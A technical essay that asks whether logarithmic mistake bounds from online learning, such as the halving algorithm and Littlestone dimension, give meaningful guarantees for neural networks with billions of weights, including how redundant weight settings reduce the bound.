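# Whether logarithmic mistake bounds say anything useful about systems as large as neural networks

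## What does a logarithmic mistake bound promise?

In machine-learning theory, online learning is the study of learners that answer questions one at a time and see the right answer after each. A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong answers such a learner will give, regardless of how many questions it gets or their order. The classical bound is logarithmic. If one of N candidate rules is right, a learner choosing among them can make at most log2 N mistakes. Since log2 N is roughly the number of binary digits in N, the bound stays low even for very long lists of rules.

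The largest neural networks compute their answers from billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. If every setting of the weights counts as a candidate rule, N is so large that its logarithm, and therefore the mistake bound, also runs to billions or trillions. Whether a bound that high is useful depends on exactly what the theorem guarantees and under which assumptions.

### The protocol and the halving algorithm

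The standard form of the theory comes from *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988). In each round, the learner receives an input, predicts the answer, and then sees the correct answer. Each wrong prediction counts as a mistake. The theory assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so an opponent who knows the learner's method may pick them.

Some restriction on the opponent is still necessary. Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in their lecture notes, *Online Learning*, that an unrestricted opponent could declare every prediction wrong. The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, a set of |H| candidate rules. The usual restriction, realizability, is the assumption that one of these rules, the target, always gives the correct answer. Here the target is the behaviour that people intend. The opponent may still ask anything, but the answers must all fit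 a single rule in H.

A small example, adapted from one of Littlestone's, shows how much the learner's method matters. A machine has heat settings 1 to 7 and runs safely below some unknown threshold. There are eight candidate rules. Rule j calls a setting safe exactly when the setting's number is below j, so rule 1 calls no setting safe and rule 8 calls all seven safe. Suppose rule 8 is the target.

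A naive learner picks any rule that fits the answers so far and follows it until it fails. If it starts with rule 1 and the questions run through settings 1 to 7 in order, all seven predictions are wrong. Rule 1 fails on setting 1, rule 2 fails on setting 2, and so on, with each failure removing only one rule. In general, this method can make |H| − 1 mistakes, or 999,999 for a million rules.

The halving algorithm consults all the surviving rules at once. The learner keeps a list of every rule that fits all the answers so far, predicts whatever the majority of the list gives, and strikes off the rules that the correct answer refutes. The proof of the bound takes a few lines:

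1. At the start the list holds |H| rules.
2. With two possible answers, at least half of the listed rules agree with the learner's prediction.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the learner strikes off all of those rules, so at most half the list remains.
4. If the prediction is right, the list shrinks or stays the same. It never grows.
5. After M mistakes, therefore, at most |H| / 2^M rules remain.
6. The target never gives a wrong answer, so it is always on the list, and at least one rule remains.
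7. Hence 1 ≤ |H| / 2^M, which rearranges to M ≤ log2|H|.

For eight rules the ceiling is three. An opponent can reach it by asking about the settings that split the list evenly. In this run the learner settles ties by predicting "unsafe":

| Setting | Rules left | Rules giving "safe" | Rules giving "unsafe" | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | unsafe | safe |
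| 6 | 5 to 8 | 7, 8 | 5, 6 | unsafe | safe |
| 7 | 7 and 8 | 8 | 7 | unsafe | safe |

Only rule 8 is left, so the learner cannot make another mistake. If the questions come in the order 1 to 7, in which the naive learner made seven mistakes, halving makes only one. On setting 1, seven of the eight rules predict "safe", and on setting 2, six of the remaining seven do. The majority is right on every setting until 7, where the last two rules tie and the learner makes its one mistake.

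For a class of a million rules, log2|H| is about 19.93, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. For a trillion rules, the limit is 39. Each doubling of the class adds one mistake to the bound. The proof ignores computing time, even though the learner has to keep track of all the rules that are still possible. It also gives every rule an equal vote. Weighting the votes by prior belief leads to a different bound, which can be much smaller for some targets.

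### More than two possible answers

Line 2 of the proof works only if there are two possible answers. With ten, the most popular answer may have the support of only a fifth of the list, so removing its supporters may not halve the list. The bound still holds, provided the learner sees the correct answer and isn't just told "wrong".

Each mistake removes at least half of the rules on the list because the learner predicts the most popular answer. When that prediction is wrong, the rules that gave the correct answer are no more numerous than the rules that gave the prediction. No rule belongs to both groups, so the rules that gave the correct answer make up at most half of the list, and only they remain. For example, suppose eight rules split three, two, two and one over four answers. The learner predicts the answer given by three rules. If the correct answer is one given by two rules, those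 two remain. If the learner were told only that its prediction was wrong, five would remain.

*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Helbertal, 2013) studies how many more mistakes a learner makes when it is told only whether its answer was right, and not what the right answer was. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) reports from that work that, with k possible answers, this restriction multiplies the best achievable number of mistakes by at most 4k log k. For some classes the factor is of order k. For a system that writes whole paragraphs, k is enormous, so telling it that its answer was wrong is much less informative than showing it what it should have written.

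Paragraphs raise a further difficulty because a request usually has many acceptable responses. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case by treating each hypothesis as a standard that marks some responses as acceptable and others not. After each attempt, a teacher shows one acceptable response without grading the learner's own. When a learner that follows the majority vote makes a mistake, it may eliminate almost no standards, because nearly all the remaining ones may accept the teacher's example. The paper constructs classes of 2d standards on which the majority rule makes at least d − 1 mistakes, which is linear in the size of the class.

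Changing how the votes are weighted restores the logarithmic bound. Every standard starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the response whose accepting standards have the greatest total weight. When the teacher's example arrives, the learner sets the weight of every standard that rejects the example to zero, and doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the example but rejects the learner's response. The total weight cannot rise, because the learner's response had at least as much weight behind it as the example did, so the doubling adds no more than the zeroing removes. But the target's weight doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total, the number of standards, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. The learner does not need to know when it has made a mistake.

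### When the count of rules misleads

The number of rules can be a poor guide to how hard a class is to learn. For example, a class might have a million rules over a million inputs, where each rule answers "yes" on one input of its own and "no" on all the others. The formula allows 19 mistakes, but halving makes at most one, because the learner predicts "no" until the correct answer is "yes", and that answer identifies the target.

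Littlestone found the measure that gets such cases right. It rests on mistake trees, which *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, describes as the strategy of an adversary. Each fork of the tree holds an input, and the two branches below it stand for the two possible answers. Here is a tree for the heat settings, with "unsafe" to the left and "safe" to the right:

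```
                 4
             /       \
          2             6
        /   \         /   \
       1     3       5     7
      / \   / \     / \   / \
 rule 1  2 3   4   5   6 7   8
```

Every path from top to bottom ends in a rule that gives exactly the answers along that path, which means that the class *shatters* the tree. The Littlestone dimension of H is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters. For the eight heat rules, it is three.

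An opponent with such a tree asks the question at the top, waits for the prediction, declares the other answer correct, and moves down that branch. The learner errs at every level, and the opponent's answers stay consistent because each path has a rule that fits it. So no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the depth of the tree.

A learner can also guarantee that it makes no more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. Littlestone's optimal algorithm works like halving, except that the learner follows the group of rules with the larger Littlestone dimension, even if that group has fewer rules. Suppose the surviving rules have dimension d. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current question would make a shattered tree of depth d + 1. So whenever the learner is wrong, the remaining group has a dimension below d. Each mistake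 lowers the dimension by at least one, and a single rule has dimension zero, so the learner makes at most d mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is therefore the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

Halving sometimes misses this optimum. One of Littlestone's examples has nine rules. Five of them answer "yes" on one private input each, and the other four all answer "yes" on a shared input but differ on two more. On the shared input, halving follows the five and predicts "no". If the correct rule is one of the four, that is a mistake and two more can follow. The optimal algorithm follows the four, because they are harder to tell apart, and makes at most two mistakes in total. Random guessing doesn't help much either. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* shows that a learner who randomizes still makes, on average against the worst sequence, at least half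 as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the exact optimum for such learners.

An older measure, the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in H produce every possible combination of answers. It belongs to the theory of learning from random samples, where the examples come from one fixed source and nobody tailors them to the learner's weaknesses. The three quantities form a chain:

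VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log2|H|.

For the first step, we build a tree from the inputs that give the VC dimension, with the first input at the top, the second at both forks below, and so on. Every path matches some rule because the class produces every combination of labels on those inputs. For the second step, a complete tree of depth d has 2^d endpoints and needs a different rule at each, so 2^d ≤ |H|.

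Both gaps can be wide, as three classes of similar size show:

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | log2 of the count, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million rules, each "yes" on one private input | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| A million threshold rules, like the heat settings | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| All yes/no patterns on 19 inputs (524,288 rules) | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The threshold row shows that a class can be easy to learn from random samples even though an opponent who picks the questions can force unlimited mistakes. No threshold rule calls setting 5 safe and setting 3 unsafe, so the VC dimension is 1 however many settings there are. But the opponent can force a mistake at every step of a binary search through the settings. If the settings form a continuous scale, the search never ends and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

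For simple geometric classes, the bound from counting rules, log2|H|, is fairly close to the exact Littlestone dimension. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, worked out that dimension for rules that label a point "yes" if it lies between two cut points. On 100 points there are 5,051 such rules, so counting allows 12 mistakes, and their formula gives 11. But exact values are known for only a handful of classes, and computing the dimension is hard in general, so for most purposes log2|H| is the bound one can actually calculate. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, use this hardness to argue that nobody can efficiently predict how many unsafe responses a language model will give.

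### Corrections, and when they come

The protocol is a rough model of how people correct an AI system over time. The inputs are the situations the system encounters, the predictions are what it does, and the hypotheses are the behaviours it might have. Each observed failure is a mistake, and each fix discards the behaviours that would have failed in the same way. Nobody has to review the successes, because Littlestone's proof also covers a learner that discards rules only after mistakes. He also showed that the learner can instead propose a complete rule and wait for a counterexample, which is close to releasing an AI system and waiting for a bug report. A learner with a mistake bound of M needs at most M + 1 proposals to reach the target. The model optimistically assumes that the intended behaviour is among the candidates and that each fix removes everything the failure refuted. It also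 counts only failures that somebody notices. An unnoticed failure rules out no behaviours, so it can recur any number of times.

Even under those assumptions, the bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone wrote that one "cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes". An opponent can repeat one easy question a million times and then ask a hard one. In the heat example, when the questions came in the order 1 to 7, the learner predicted the first six correctly and got the last one wrong.

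*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) also separates the number of mistakes from the time of the last one, for a system that must produce valid strings of an unknown language. If two candidate languages share n strings, the system can safely produce those strings but must then guess, so an opponent can force a mistake at step n + 1. The total is one mistake, however large n is. For a finite list of languages, the paper gives an algorithm that achieves both the logarithmic number of mistakes and the earliest possible last mistake. For an endless list, it proves that the two aims conflict. On some lists, an opponent can force any algorithm that meets the best known time limit for its last mistake to make a number of mistakes proportional to the target's place on the list, while an algorithm that makes its last mistake later can keep to a logarithmic number.

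A long run without mistakes therefore doesn't reduce the number of mistakes the bound still allows. A learner with a bound of 19 that has made no mistakes in a million rounds may still make 19 in later rounds.

The timing of mistakes becomes predictable only if we also assume that inputs come at random from one fixed source. The learner can then keep each rule until it makes a mistake, and stop once a rule has gone long enough without one. By the arithmetic in *Online learning* (Blum, 2025), a learner with a bound of 19 mistakes can be 99% sure that a rule errs on at most 1% of inputs once the rule has been right on about 755 in a row, and it will find such a rule within about 14,400 inputs. If the source later changes, the learner can no longer be 99% sure of the rule, but it will still make at most 19 mistakes in total.

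### Three yardsticks

A bound is vacuous when it is true but too weak to rule out anything that matters. What matters depends on how the bound is used, so calling it vacuous or meaningful tells readers little unless the standard is stated.

The weakest test of a mistake bound is whether it is smaller than the number of predictions the system makes. A system can't make more mistakes than predictions, so a bound of 19 mistakes rules out nothing over 15 rounds. Over a million rounds, the same bound guarantees an error rate below 0.002%.

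A harder test is to compare the bound with the number of corrections people can supply, because someone has to notice each mistake and provide the right answer. For a system that makes a trillion predictions, a bound of one billion mistakes limits the error rate to one in a thousand. But if the people in charge can supply only a million corrections a year, they might need a thousand years to correct a billion mistakes.

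The bound can also be compared with the number of mistakes that the people affected can tolerate, which depends on the consequences of a mistake. Users of a spelling checker will put up with thousands, but in some applications even one is intolerable. The bound, log2|H|, guarantees zero mistakes only when the class H contains a single rule, so there is nothing to learn.

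## How many mistakes are allowed if every setting of the weights counts?

To apply the bound to a neural network, we must first choose the hypothesis class. The simplest choice is to fix the network's wiring and count every setting of its weights as a separate rule. The target is again the behaviour people intend, and realizability means some setting produces exactly that behaviour.

### From weights to mistakes

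Suppose the network has P weights and a computer stores each of them in b bits. One weight can take 2^b values, so the whole network has (2^b)^P = 2^(bP) settings, and

log2|H| = b × P.

The mistake bound is therefore the size, in bits, of the file that holds the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a network with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes, so the halving algorithm can make up to 112 billion mistakes. For a network with a trillion weights, the bound is 16 trillion. Storing each weight in 4 bits would only lower these bounds to 28 billion and 4 trillion.

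OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" in September 2026. The table assumes that each user asks for ten answers and supplies one sound correction a week.

| Weights | Mistake bound | Time until answers outnumber the bound | Time to supply that many corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.12 × 10^11 | about 9 weeks | about 93 weeks |
| 1 trillion | 1.6 × 10^13 | about 26 years | about 256 years |

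The number of predictions exceeds the smaller network's mistake bound only after nine weeks, so the bound rules nothing out before then. It would take 100 times as long, about 18 years, for the bound to guarantee that 99% of the answers were right. For the larger network, that would take about 2,600 years.

The trillion-weight bound is vacuous when compared with the corrections people can supply, since nobody will run one model for 256 years. The 93 weeks for the smaller network look feasible only if more than a billion people each find a real mistake every week and know the right answer.

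The smaller bound allows 93 mistakes per user, and the larger one allows about 13,300. Users might forgive 93 clumsy sentences, but the bound applies to mistakes of any kind, so it would also allow 93 pieces of dangerous advice.

### A network that reaches the bound

These figures might be high only because the proof gives a loose bound. A network could have a vast number of weight settings and still be easy to learn, like the class in the previous section, which has a million rules but can be learned with only one mistake. To find out, we need to know how many mistakes an opponent can force.

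The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, so it gives a lower limit on it. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied the VC dimension of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. They designed a network that works as a lookup table. Each question consists of two numbers, j and i, and the answer is the i-th binary digit of the j-th weight. If the answers to the first four questions about a weight should be yes, no, yes and yes, that weight begins 0.1011 in binary. The first layer picks out the weight, and the later layers strip off its digits one at a time until they reach the right one.

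With n table weights of 16 digits each, there are 16n questions, and every pattern of answers corresponds to some setting of the weights. An opponent can therefore ask each question once and declare every prediction wrong without contradicting itself. The opponent could publish the full list of questions in advance, because the questions don't depend on the learner's predictions. With 7 billion table weights, the learner makes 1.12 × 10^11 mistakes. Reading the table takes only 514 more parameters, by the formula in the paper, and 83 layers.

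Counting the settings gives a bound close to the 16n mistakes that the opponent can force. Even if the 514 extra parameters take 64 bits each, b × P is 16n + 32,896. In practice, the usual 16-bit formats use some bits for the scale of the number, so the same trick would force between half and two thirds as many mistakes, which is still tens of billions.

So for some networks the bound is close to exact, and no learner could do much better, because the class includes every possible table of 16n arbitrary answers. But nobody wants an AI system to follow a random table, and most networks don't have this design. In an ordinary network, many weight settings may behave alike, which would lower the count. Proving a smaller bound requires facts like these about the network or the target.

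### Weights with unlimited precision

The calculation so far depends on rounding the weights. In mathematical work, weights are usually real numbers with infinitely many digits, so the lookup table is no longer limited to 16 digits per weight. Each further digit requires only five more layers. More generally, Bartlett and colleagues show that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. Deep networks can therefore store many answers per weight, but always a finite number.

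The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even for the smallest possible network, which has one input and one unit that outputs "yes" when the input is above a threshold. This network is the heat-setting example on a continuous scale, so the opponent can continue the binary search forever and force an unlimited number of mistakes.

Rounding stops them. A threshold with 16 binary digits has 65,536 possible positions, and the search ends after 16 mistakes.

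A margin, which is a guarantee that no question comes too close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and every question is at least 0.001 away from the threshold. The learner tracks the gap between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", and predicts as if the threshold were in the middle. Each mistake at least halves the gap. Since the gap can't shrink below 0.001, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many digits the threshold has. For an AI system, a margin would mean that borderline cases never arise, which is a strong assumption about both the world and the intended behaviour.

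### Bounds that ignore the number of weights

A margin can make the size of the network irrelevant. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) prove this in *Online Learning of Neural Networks* for networks whose units output only +1 or −1. The inputs are points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and each first-layer unit cuts the ball in two along a flat boundary. Their first assumption is that every input is at least γ from all of these boundaries.

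The resulting bound depends on a packing number, the largest number of points that fit in the ball when each pair is separated by at least one flat cut and every cut stays at least γ away from all the points. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the learner makes at most the packing number divided by γ² mistakes. For some networks, an opponent can force as many mistakes as the packing number. The cuts divide the ball into regions, and later layers can give each region any answer, like the earlier lookup table with regions in place of digits, so the opponent can force a mistake by asking one question in each region.

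The packing number can grow exponentially with the dimension. For 100 dimensions and a margin of 0.01, Daniely and colleagues' formula gives at least 10^100 regions. No physical network could store that many independent answers, so b × P is the better bound for any real network. The margin bound is so high because it covers networks of every width.

The upper estimate of the number of mistakes falls if only a few directions in the input affect the answer. With k such directions, k replaces the input dimension d in the estimate, even if the learner doesn't know which directions they are. At a margin of 0.1, the upper estimate is about 340,000 mistakes for three directions and 6 × 10^13 for ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

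Daniely and colleagues also consider a stronger assumption, a margin of γ at every unit in every layer. The number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

log|Y| / γ^(4L+2),

where |Y| is the number of possible answers and L is the number of hidden layers, those between input and output. Neither the number of weights nor the input dimension appears in the formula.

Each unit takes a weighted vote of the units before it, and the margin rules out close votes. A random sample of those units, drawn in proportion to their weights, can therefore reproduce the result on every input. About 1/γ⁴ units are enough, even if the layer has billions. Each sampled unit needs its own sample from the layer below, so working back from the output through L layers leaves about 1/γ^(4L) units of the first layer. Learning each of those takes about 1/γ² mistakes, for a total of about 1/γ^(4L + 2).

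With two possible answers, log|Y| is 1 in base 2, and the formula gives:

| Margin | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 16,384 | 4.4 × 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 10^6 | 10^14 | 10^42 |
| 0.01 | 10^12 | 10^28 | 10^84 |

The bound does not depend on the network's size, but at a margin of 0.1 and a depth of three it is 10^14, about six times the figure for a trillion weights at 16 bits.

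The table also leaves out large constants. At a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 voters per sample, while the proof uses roughly 100 million. The learner must also know the margin and the exponent in advance. Without them, Daniely and colleagues' best guarantee is the fourth power of the original bound, so 10^14 becomes 10^56.

The true number may be far lower. The only general lower bound they give for this setting is on the order of 1/γ², or about 100 mistakes at a margin of 0.1, provided the input has at least 100 dimensions. They leave open whether the exponential growth with depth is necessary. If it isn't, margins could yield useful bounds for deep networks.

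### Answers written one token at a time

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from the text so far. If it can make a mistake at every token, longer answers might need a much higher bound.

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) works out how the number of mistakes depends on the number of steps. In the paper's model, an unknown rule produces one token at each step, the last token is the answer, and the learner makes a mistake when it gets that token wrong.

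If the teacher reveals every step of the correct text, the learner can limit its mistakes to the Littlestone dimension of the next-token rules, however long the text is. For each possible chain of steps, the learner considers the remaining rules that would produce it, and it predicts the chain whose rules have the largest Littlestone dimension. Each wrong prediction then lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one, as in Littlestone's optimal algorithm. Doron-Arad and colleagues credit *Verify to Amplify* with an independent proof of this bound.

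If the teacher reveals only the final token, the number of mistakes can grow with the answer's length, but no faster than the logarithm of that length. Some classes reach that rate, and others show no growth. For a network with rounded weights, the limit of b × P mistakes still applies, because running the same rules for more steps doesn't create new rules. For a 7-billion-weight model that always picks its next token by a fixed rule, the limit stays at 1.12 × 10^11 wrong answers, however long the answers are.

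Seeing the intermediate steps can matter more for computing time than for the number of mistakes. Doron-Arad and colleagues examine rules that compute a weighted sum of the last d bits and compare it with a threshold. The best possible number of mistakes is of order d² at any length, with or without the steps. This bound is finite even though the weights are real numbers, because the inputs are strings of bits. Under a standard computational hardness assumption, however, no fast learner that sees only final tokens can keep its mistakes to a polynomial number. A fast learner that sees every step can keep them to at most order d² log d.

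This all assumes that the text so far fully determines the next token. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, and a logarithmic bound can then fail even with only two hypotheses. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove this with two generators that look at the last bit and either repeat it or flip it. One flips it a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. A learner that sees single steps can soon tell which generator it faces. But if it sees only the final bit after 11 steps from the same starting point, that bit is 1 with probability 0.4998 under one generator and 0.5002 under the other.

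Telling the generators apart takes on the order of 4^11 answers, about four million. Over that time the learner can make on the order of 2^11, or about 2,000, more mistakes than someone who knew the generator from the start. Judging by the number of hypotheses alone, we would expect only one. Choosing the wrong generator adds only one mistake in 2,048 answers, but the total grows exponentially with the number of steps.

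### Are mistake bounds for safe responses out of reach?

Since b × P is so high, it would help to know the exact Littlestone dimension of a class that matters for safety. Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can compute it efficiently, or even approximate it, for a language model's safe responses.

They treat each possible response as a rule that marks every token as belonging to the response or not. The safe responses form the hypothesis class, and the target is the safest response to a particular harmful request. As the model writes, it decides whether each candidate token belongs to the target, and each wrong decision is a mistake. The best possible bound on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

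Here Spelda and Stritecky rely on a theorem from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017). If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems holds, no fast algorithm can closely approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class. Spelda and Stritecky consider the resulting unpredictability an advantage because it also keeps attackers from breaking the model's safety training in a predictable way.

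The theorem is correct, but it leaves much less unknown than this argument suggests. It applies to classes written out in full, as a table of tokens and responses. For such a class, log2 of the number of responses is always an upper bound on the Littlestone dimension, so a list of a trillion safe responses has a dimension of at most 39. Manurangsi (2022) later proved in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, under related conjectures, that fast algorithms can estimate the dimension essentially no better than by always answering "one". For the trillion responses, the true value is still between 1 and 39, so anyone who can tolerate 39 mistakes doesn't need a closer estimate.

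The theorem is also about the hardest classes. Other classes, such as thresholds and intervals, have simple formulas, and nobody has shown that real collections of safe responses resemble the artificial classes in the proof. Spelda and Stritecky assume that the safe responses come from the same construction as those classes.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best learner makes against the worst opponent. A language model isn't the best learner, and most of its users aren't trying to defeat it, so even the exact dimension wouldn't predict how often it gives unsafe answers. Testers can estimate that rate from a sample of requests. Manurangsi and Rubinstein caution that their result doesn't clearly make any particular application intractable. They point out that a fast learner might still play optimally without being able to compute its mistake bound.

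They do conclude that finding the worst possible questions is intractable for the opponent, which gives some support to the claim about attackers. But an attacker usually wants one harmful answer, which doesn't require the longest possible series of mistakes.

Spelda and Stritecky's demonstration with chatbots doesn't close these gaps. They picked a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the "safe" response to a question about it, counted 13 tokens, and took 13 as the mistake bound. When they attached the paper to the request, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash began their answers with that sentence. When they only named the paper, GPT-4o wrote something else. This shows that models can quote a document they are given. But Littlestone dimension is a property of a whole class, not the number of tokens in one response. A class with only one response has dimension zero, and a class with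 dimension 13 needs at least 8,192 responses.

The hardness is more serious for neural networks, because 2^(1.12 × 10^11) weight settings are too many to write out in a table. The class is instead given as a program that computes the answer from the weights and an input. Manurangsi recounts an earlier result that computing the Littlestone dimension of a class in this form is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Even deciding whether the dimension is zero is NP-hard. A fast method that works for every network is therefore very unlikely, and getting a figure below b × P requires an argument about the particular network or target.

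## How many distinct behaviours do the weight settings produce?

The bound b × P comes from counting every weight setting separately, but two different settings can produce networks that answer every question identically. Each correct answer rules out both networks or neither, so the halving algorithm can treat them as one rule. If the learner keeps only one network for each behaviour before the first question, the proof still works, and the bound becomes log2 of the number of distinct behaviours.

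A toy network has two weights, u and v, each a whole number from 0 to 15, and classifies a heat setting as safe exactly when the setting's number is below u + v. There are 256 pairs of weights but only 31 possible sums, so on a machine with settings 0 to 29, the network has 31 distinct behaviours. Counting behaviours instead of weight pairs lowers the bound from 8 mistakes to 4.

The learner could also keep all 256 pairs and give each one a vote. Suppose K of the |H| settings produce the target. Those K always stay on the list, so K ≤ |H| / 2^M, which gives

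M ≤ log2|H| − log2 K.

Sixteen pairs add up to 15, so the learner makes at most 4 mistakes when the target is 15. Only one pair adds up to 0, so the bound for that target stays at 8. Removing duplicates gives the same bound for every target, while pooling their votes gives a smaller bound for targets that many settings produce.

### Reordering the hidden units

If we swap two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the total is the same apart from rounding. A layer of 4,096 units has 4096! possible orders, so counting them all as one saves up to log2(4096!), or about 43,250 bits.

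At 16 bits per weight, a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 268 million bits, so the saving is about 0.016%. It is just as negligible in other large layers. Specifying a unit's position among 4,096 takes at most 12 bits, while its incoming weights take 65,536.

With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the network's answers exactly the same. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that uses 8 bits for the scale of a number, each unit has at most 256 such rescaled versions, which saves up to another 8 bits. Together the two symmetries save at most 20 of every 65,536 bits. At that rate, the bound for a network with 7 billion weights would fall by 34 million mistakes from 112 billion.

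### Duplicates that rounding creates

Rounding can make networks with unrelated weights behave alike. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) count such duplicates among implementations. An implementation is the weights together with all the rules for rounding numbers inside the network. They give each implementation a prior weight, its share of belief before any data, and add up the prior weights of all implementations that have the same loss, or penalty for wrong answers, on every input in a declared set. If the total is w, the behaviour takes log2(1/w) bits to specify. When all prior weights are equal, this is the pooled bound from the toy network, log2|H| − log2 K.

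The smallest example has three implementations, with weights (−1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, +1), and each has a prior weight of 1/3. The first two behave alike. Naming the first implementation takes log2 3, or 1.585 bits. Naming its behaviour takes log2(3/2), or 0.585 bits, which is exactly one bit less because the pair has a combined prior weight of 2/3.

They also checked two slightly larger families exhaustively. Each network has a 3 by 3 weight matrix, one of two rounding precisions and 125 possible inputs. With weights of −1 or +1, there are 1,024 implementations. Three of them produce the behaviour under study, so specifying it takes 8.415 bits instead of 10.000, a reduction of 16%. With weights of −1, 0 or +1, ten of the 39,366 implementations produce the behaviour, and the number of bits falls from 15.265 to 11.943, a reduction of 22%.

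The savings are smaller in complete language models, and Eamaz and Soltanalian certify every parameter only in tiny ones. The models in one group have 9,472 parameters each and pick a symbol out of a short random list. Those in the other have 11,072 parameters each and predict the next character of Shakespeare. All of these models round their inputs before the first layer, so many slightly different input weights lead to the same rounded numbers and hence the same output for every possible text. This removes 1,440 to 3,206 of about 54,000 bits in the first group and 2,589 to 6,986 of about 87,600 bits in the second, or 3% to 8% across both groups.

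The lower figure tightens a guarantee about average error on randomly drawn text. For one Shakespeare model, the upper bound on loss falls from 5.31 to 5.24 bits per character. Assigning equal probability to all 65 characters would give a loss of 6.02.

One audit of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, saves only about 15 bits out of several million, but it compared the network with fewer than 50,000 one-weight variations, so it could not have saved more than 16. Another audit, of a version of the output layer with two-valued weights, found 50,623 weights whose signs can be flipped in any combination without changing a prediction, which saves 50,623 bits. These savings are minimums, since there may be undiscovered duplicate weight settings.

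### Agreement on tested inputs

The 50,623 free signs in GPT-2 are free only on a list of 23,735 contexts. On other text, flipping them may change the answer.

In a further experiment, Eamaz and Soltanalian ran three small character models under 256 combinations of rounding rules. For each model, between 18 and 29 combinations matched the most precise version's four-character continuation on all 256 test passages. The researchers then tried 8,192 new passages. On 97 to 127 of these, depending on the model, at least one of the matching combinations gave a different continuation.

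A guarantee about average error can account for such disagreements by adding a small allowance. For OLMoE, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the allowance is about 0.2% for any combination of sign flips among 27,550 output weights. A mistake bound has no such allowance, because the opponent may choose the passages where the supposed duplicates differ.

Counting only the behaviours on the test inputs doesn't solve this. With 256 yes/no questions, there are at most 2^256 patterns of answers, so the bound is at most 256 mistakes, however large the network. That limit is uninformative, because no system can make more than 256 mistakes on 256 questions.

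### Weights that are almost equivalent

Weight settings that produce exactly the same behaviour may be rare, while those that produce nearly the same behaviour are common. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how common these near-duplicates are. Its main quantity for a trained network is the local learning coefficient, λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ by the volume of nearby weight settings that perform almost as well.

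A trained network's weights lie in the region of all nearby settings whose average loss is within a small tolerance ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Specifying the region therefore takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved.

Suppose the loss of a network with two weights is u² + v². The settings within the tolerance form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. Now suppose the loss is (u + v)², so that only the sum matters, as in the toy network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this example. The settings within the tolerance form a strip along the line u + v = 0 whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. In general, λ is d/2 for a network with d weights if the data determine every weight,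 and lower if there is redundancy.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a description length, the number of bits needed to specify a hypothesis in an agreed code. With n training examples, the best tolerance is about 1/n, because greater precision would add more bits to the description of the hypothesis than it would remove from the description of the data. The leading term of the hypothesis's description length is then λ log n, compared with (d/2) log n for a network without redundancy.

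For a network with 6.9 billion weights and a billion examples, (d/2) log2 n is about 1.03 × 10^11 bits, which is close to the size of the file at 16 bits per weight. So almost any improvement must come from a low λ. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and got values in the hundreds. With λ = 500, λ log2 n would be about 15,000 bits, nearly seven orders of magnitude less.

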